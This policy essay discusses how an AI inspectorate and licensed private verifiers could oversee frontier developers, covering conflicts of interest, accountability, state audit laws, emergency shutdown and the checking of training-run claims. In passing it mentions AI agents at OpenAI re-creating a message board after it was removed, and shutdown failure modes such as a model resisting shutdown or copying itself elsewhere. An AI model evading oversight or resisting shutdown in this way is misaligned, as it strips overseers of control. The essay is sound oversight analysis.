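A ban on owning developers' shares would exclude fewer experts, because most people can sell. American officials who must sell shares to take a job can already ask to postpone the tax on their gains. Recruits are harder to accommodate if they hold shares they aren't yet allowed to sell. They could start by inspecting other companies, although this is awkward too, since bad news about one developer might raise a rival's share price. Board members need the same rule and should be checked every year. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, the American brokerage industry's watchdog, in which members meant to represent the public acquire new conflicts of interest over time.

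The Cato Institute's *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* proposes nearly the opposite of a share ban. It would pay examiners bonuses tied to the value of a bank's debt and shares, and another bonus tied to when they take over a failing bank. This makes some sense for banks, because a bank loses value for its investors when it is about to collapse. It would work badly for AI, because a developer's share price may rise when it releases a risky model early, and the inspector's bonus would rise with it.

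Cooling-off periods, which bar people from joining a company they inspected for a set time, are harder to judge. There is good evidence that regulators value the chance to take such jobs. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied payroll data on 22 million American federal employees. Limits on later employment apply only to employees whose basic salary is above a threshold, and an unusual number earned just below it. They seem to have given up some pay to avoid the limits. Agencies with broad regulatory powers accounted for most of the effect. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) adds that these agencies have more autonomy and attract more lobbying from industries that pay well. An AI inspectorate would have all of these features.

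It is less clear that hoping for a job makes regulators lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for this among state bank examiners. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly one in three American banks had a former regulator, or someone who had advised one, on its board. Regulators disciplined those banks less effectively. The researchers attribute this to bias created by the connections, rather than to favours in return or inside knowledge of how to evade the rules. If so, a former inspector can influence old colleagues even if nobody promised her anything. A law could let her work for a developer after a year but bar her for much longer from dealing with the inspectorate on its behalf.

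America already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they supervised. In AI, a researcher's knowledge can go out of date in a year, so some experts would never apply to an inspectorate with the same rule. The inspectorate could pay people while they wait. If 25 of its 250 staff left each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $5m, or 5% of the staff budget. That seems worth paying for senior inspectors. Basing the rule on inspectors' duties rather than their salaries would remove the incentive to refuse a pay rise.

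Inspectors who rotate between developers need time to learn about each new company. If this took six months, about 17 of every 100 inspectors would still be learning at any moment if they moved every three years, compared with 10 if they moved every five. A developer could also exploit a complete change of team to reopen old arguments. Moving a few inspectors at a time would avoid this, and shared technical staff could provide some continuity.

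Examinations that compare all the developers on one question, such as how quickly they investigate alarms, don't require inspectors to keep starting again. A team that has grown used to one company's excuses for a problem may notice that the other four have fixed it. But these comparisons don't reveal a weakness that every developer shares. They also give one team access to several companies' secrets, so the inspectors would have to be careful not to pass one developer's methods to another.

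Peer review could catch what both kinds of team miss. Experts from several countries already review national nuclear regulators through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Similarly, AISI might repeat a sample of an American inspectorate's tests, or a second team inside the inspectorate might try to prove the first one wrong. Reviewers need almost as much expertise as the original inspectors, and few people have it. Reviewing a random tenth of the findings would keep inspectors careful without occupying too many of these experts. Urgent orders should not have to wait for a review.

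### Holding the inspectorate to account

Independence can also protect laziness or bad judgement. Zaring (2023) complains that American bank regulators operated in secret and without supervision from Congress, the president or the courts. *Slaughter* has since given the president more control over many federal agencies, but it does not open their records. An AI inspectorate would need to keep model weights and training methods confidential, and it might be tempted to hide its own mistakes as well.

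The head of the inspectorate should report to the legislature at least once a year and answer questions from a committee, partly in private. Legislators can't judge a test of deception very well, but they can ask why a serious finding has stayed open for a year. The inspectorate could publish the number and age of open findings and list every meeting its leaders hold with developers or ministers. A manager who overruled an inspector would have to write down why, and the inspectorate could later publish a version without trade secrets. These records would help show whether leniency came from the influence of the company or a politician, or from an honest disagreement.

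An inspector general, an internal watchdog with authority to read the agency's records, could investigate individual decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found out why the agency had let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the notice the law required. An American inspectorate should therefore answer to the Government Accountability Office as well, and the National Audit Office could do similar work in Britain. Both offices could check whether inspectors had followed up warnings and recorded their reasons, and neither would need to decide whether a model was dangerous.

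Employees of the developers would be among the inspectorate's best sources, but they would risk a lot by speaking to it. California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers, but mainly employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team might notice that a monitor has stopped working. The law should protect anyone who reports to the inspectorate in good faith, including contractors, and should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids it. British law already gives workers more protection when they go to a regulator on an official list than when they go to a journalist, so ministers could add an AI inspectorate to that list.

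Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal is of limited use if the company can quietly stop giving them interesting work. Inspectors should therefore try to hide who contacted them. If an engineer reports a broken monitor, the inspectors could ask several teams for a month of monitoring records as part of a routine inspection and find the gap themselves. This is easier if they regularly ask for such records.

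The inspectorate's own staff also need a way to challenge its decisions. At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which other experts then review. An AI inspector could do the same if her managers refused to act on a finding, and the inspectorate could tell the legislature how many dissents it received and how it resolved them.

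## Can private evaluators work under public authority?

Many of the experts an inspectorate would need already work for private evaluators such as METR. A government could license those organisations instead of hiring their staff. It would give them legal rights of access to developers but keep the power to punish a developer or stop a model. By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws that use parts of this idea, and California was considering a much fuller version.

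### Regulatory markets and IVOs

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a system of "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some kind of accident. It licenses private regulators, and every developer must pay one for oversight. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and can penalise them. They compete for business, which should push them towards better and cheaper methods. The government monitors the results and can revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the required outcomes.

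Dean Ball proposed a similar scheme, which he calls private governance, before he joined OpenAI. According to AI Frontiers, the nonprofit Fathom turned it into a model law, in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's version is less demanding for developers, because they can choose whether to take part, and those that do get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl complains that it leaves out an important part of Hadfield and Clark's design, the private regulator's power to penalise a developer while keeping it as a client. Fathom's verifier can only refuse a certificate, and it loses the fees if it does.

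Both versions work best when the government can observe the outcome. If it licensed regulators for self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles and soon see whose clients were dangerous. Catastrophes caused by frontier models are too rare for the government to judge verifiers this way. Suppose a good verifier oversees five developers, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad verifier oversees five others, each with a 1% chance (these figures are invented). The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95% for the good verifier's clients and still about 60% for the bad verifier's. The government would probably see two clean records and renew both licences, even though one verifier had allowed ten times as much risk as the other.

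So officials could not rely on outcomes to decide who deserved a licence. They would have to examine the verifiers' work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests. That would require much of the expertise the government had hoped to leave to the market.

### Freedman's defence and the objections to it

Scholl quotes Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, who thinks private verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that are part of politics. A verifier would find out whether a model hides its errors, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. An event in June 2026 gives this argument some support. White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and they could not have given a private organisation the same order so easily.

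Scholl replies that good evidence isn't enough to keep a subject out of politics. Vaccines are safe, he says, but they have become a political issue anyway, and Freedman proposes nothing to stop the same thing happening to AI testing. A hostile government could also threaten a verifier's licence. The separation would still have some use, because a government that wanted to suppress a finding would have to do it more openly. But verifiers would need a right to appeal to a court before losing a licence.

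The best-supported objection is about money. Scholl and AI Frontiers both expect developers to choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl predicts that the verifiers will then do the least the government's rules allow and compete on speed and price. Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies behaved much like that.

If the state assigned each verifier and paid it from a levy, most of this objection would no longer apply. A developer could not reward a lenient verifier by renewing its contract, and a verifier could report a serious failure without losing income. Assignment would help even evaluators that take no fees. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

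The state would have to pay for computing as well as salaries. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free OpenAI model credits, supplied by the company, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. There is no evidence that this distorted their findings, but an inspector who depends on the inspected company's AI to read the evidence isn't fully independent of that company.

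Some objections would remain. Verifiers' staff could still hope for jobs at developers. Scholl warns that verifiers would have less reason to improve their methods if they no longer competed for clients. The state could give more work to verifiers whose results another team had reproduced, but then verifiers would be trying to please the state, and a state that wanted its AI industry to grow quickly might prefer lenient verifiers.

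Public payment also does not make the threat to revoke a licence more believable. If three verifiers split the inspection of all developers equally and the state revoked one's licence, the other two would each have to do 50% more work. Officials would probably hesitate, as governments have hesitated to destroy large accounting firms.

### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 813, the main bill among California's new AI laws, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, says that it doesn't require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* nevertheless implies in its headline that developers must now have audits, and AI Frontiers wrongly says that the bill failed.

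The confusion is understandable because legislators rewrote the bill several times. In early versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private regulators for three years at a time. Certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Another version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission with one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for best practice. Legislators removed both the legal protection and the commission before the final vote, so AI Frontiers is right that the liability shield failed, although the bill itself did not fail.

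The final law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. An IVO may accept money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. However, a developer that dislikes one IVO's findings can hire another next time. The agency must also take advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

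Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require it to report its findings on any particular developer. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, although a court hearing a claim for damages can consider an audit.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits that check compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the auditor must give its report to the company it audited. Anyone can complain about an auditor, and the agency can investigate the auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the enacted version, the ban on seeking or accepting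 such a job applies only while they are taking part in the audit.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois went further in July with SB 315. Large developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

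The auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding one. Illinois limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including risks from models used only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An audit of those risks might well have been useful at OpenAI before July. But the developer still picks the auditor, and Illinois has no licensing system for removing bad auditors.

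Connecticut's pilot, which became law in the spring of 2026, has almost the opposite strengths. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. This gives the state some control over who can issue certificates, but developers can do business without one. A certificate gives them an advantage in court.

| | California | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
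| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, since the scheme works by offering an advantage in court |
| Who chooses the auditor | A developer that wants an audit | The developer | Typically the developer, from up to five approved bodies |
| Who sees the report | The audited company; the state receives only a general yearly report from each IVO | The developer, and others under the law's rules on reporting and publication | A court, if the developer relies on its certificate |
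| What follows a failure | No automatic penalty, but a court may consider the audit | The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer has broken the law | The developer has no certificate to use in its defence |

Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* reports that the law's maximum penalty is $3m per violation and that private citizens can't sue under it. For a company as rich as Anthropic, the embarrassment of a bad audit would probably matter more than the penalty.

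Virginia's legislature has so far only ordered a study of how the state could license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition campaigns for such audits and may be optimistic about the date.

### California's November report

Newsom changed his position after the summer's break-ins. On 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety laws, including some measures from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised them, which may help explain why licensed verifiers are so prominent in the report.

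The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that every large developer had to meet. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests and keep checking developers during training, development and deployment. They would have access to the people and information they needed and would give the state unredacted findings, whereas OpenAI's current agreements let the company redact its evaluators' reports. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

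Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says that the developer, not the verifier, would have to prove whether it was complying. If it failed to do so, a court could forbid it to develop models further until it had. Showing that you have followed a rule is much easier than showing that a model is safe. A developer could demonstrate that its monitoring was working last month, for instance. But the burden would become unreasonable if the standards were as broad as "the model must not be dangerous", since nobody knows how to prove that.

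The report is less definite about who should choose the verifier. According to CalMatters, it recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. Given the evidence from Gujarat, this may be the most important choice the report leaves open. The report also seems to assume that developers will keep paying for audits, because it proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If developers could still choose their auditors and negotiate the price, the surcharge would give them another reason to buy a cheap audit, but it would do little harm if the state set the price and assigned the auditor. Verifiers could also use CalCompute to analyse logs without asking a developer for free credits.

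### Emergency shutdown

Under a California proposal, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask a judge to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance.

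Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. Wiblin describes how they would test for ways a shutdown might fail, such as a model resisting it, a model copying itself elsewhere, or an outsider getting into the controls. An independent verifier would check the plan. A legal order is of little use if the company can't carry it out. At OpenAI in July, agents had a new message board within days after the company rebuilt the system that had housed the old one.

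The report also proposes requiring developers to tell the state about any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap that amount. The governor's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger (2026)*, says the cap is meant to reduce the danger from AI that designs its own successor without human input.

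A cap would be hard for verifiers to enforce. If an AI system improves the software that developers use to train models, the work is partly AI research and partly ordinary programming. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel research to get round a loose definition. A verifier would need to see how a developer classified particular jobs, because a quarterly total would hide any relabelling.

### What happens to the report next

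CalMatters reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin noticed that Becerra also endorsed standards and independent verification when he welcomed the report but did not mention the cap on automated research.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's contribution on independent evaluation, but he did not commit it to every recommendation. Before joining Anthropic, Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's existing law. *Trust but Verify* favours letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, but also says California needs better ways of evaluating them. The November report would rely less on trust, because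 the state would set the minimum those practices had to achieve.

No bill had followed by early December. Legislators could not propose one until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and the speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a priority, so some version seems likely to pass.

The law might not take effect soon. If legislators passed it in the ordinary way in 2027, it would start in January 2028. They could make it start immediately with a two-thirds vote, but a few hesitant Democrats might then demand weaker rules. If Becerra called a special session, a simple majority would be enough, and the law would start about three months after the session ended. Wiblin wants one of the faster routes because he thinks AI could begin doing nearly all the work of developing its successors as early as the summer of 2027. That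 forecast is very uncertain, but even if he is wrong, a year would be a long wait for this industry.

Developers could also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that the law violates free speech, regulates activity outside California or lets the state shut down a model without a fair hearing. Prompt court review would help answer the last objection. Finding verifiers may be harder than defending the law in court, because there aren't yet enough of them to audit every developer in depth.

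### The federal options

The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar system nationwide. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026 as a successor to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to AI Frontiers, the largest developers would have to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. This would combine Illinois's compulsory audits with Connecticut's licensing. However, developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers.

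Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it, and he has called demands for a slowdown a conspiracy.

The main alternative to licensed verifiers is a single watchdog funded by AI developers and modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by the more than 3,000 American brokerage firms it oversees. Most firms that deal with the public must join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A proposal for an AI version had not become law either.

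A clear advantage of a single watchdog over competing IVOs is that a developer could not leave it for a more lenient rival. But the industry would have more influence over it, because the heads of five AI companies could agree on what they want from a watchdog more easily than the thousands of brokers overseen by FINRA can. A board with a majority of genuinely independent members would help limit that influence, as would a public regulator with the power and expertise to overrule the watchdog.

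American law also limits what a private watchdog can do alone. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business without any government official's approval. If a private AI verifier could order a developer to withdraw its main model, courts might well object for the same reason. California's report avoids this problem by leaving shutdown orders to state officials.

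### Checking a claim about a training run

Private verifiers suit some inspections better than others. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They considered how large the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits of models, especially audits that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle audits of security and governance, and tests that only involve asking a model questions and checking its answers.

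Suppose a developer tells the state that it trained a new model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, that monitoring was on throughout, and that the model never learned to hide its errors. Stein and colleagues' criteria suggest dividing the work roughly as follows.

| What the developer claims | What would have to be checked | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model doesn't hide errors | Its answers to a large set of test questions | A licensed private verifier |
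| Monitoring ran throughout | Monitoring logs, records of alarms, interviews with staff | A licensed private verifier, with officials available to compel answers |
| No earlier version learned to hide errors | Saved copies of the model, its raw reasoning and internal activity, the training data | Government inspectors, with private experts to help |
| The run used 10,000 chips for 90 days | Records of which jobs ran on which chips, and of electricity use | Either, as long as they can visit the data centre |

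Giving governance audits to private bodies is the most doubtful part. Stein and colleagues recommend it partly because such audits are well established elsewhere, but company auditors and rating agencies have also failed badly. Private audits seem reasonable if the state assigns the verifier and takes over when an employee refuses to answer or two accounts conflict.

However the work is divided, its findings can be more or less certain. Brundage and colleagues grade that certainty in four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-2 involves deeper access and a wider look at the company, AAL-3 comes closer to continuous checking, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

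The invented run should have used 21.6m chip-hours (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days). Suppose the data centre's records show 24m. In an AAL-1 audit, the verifier might never see those records, and would report only that the documents the developer supplied were consistent with its claims. At AAL-2, she could find the extra 2.4m chip-hours and ask the engineers to explain them. If they said that some jobs had crashed and restarted, she could look for the crashes in the logs.

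She still couldn't rule out that someone had edited the logs, or that the developer had trained a second model in a data centre she didn't know about. To do that, she would need continuous records of all the developer's computing that the developer could not alter. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. A California law passed in 2027 could therefore sensibly require a verifier to say whether she had found evidence against the developer's claims, but not to certify that the developer had told the truth. The state could make such an audit more reliable by heavily penalising false records and protecting the engineers who expose them.
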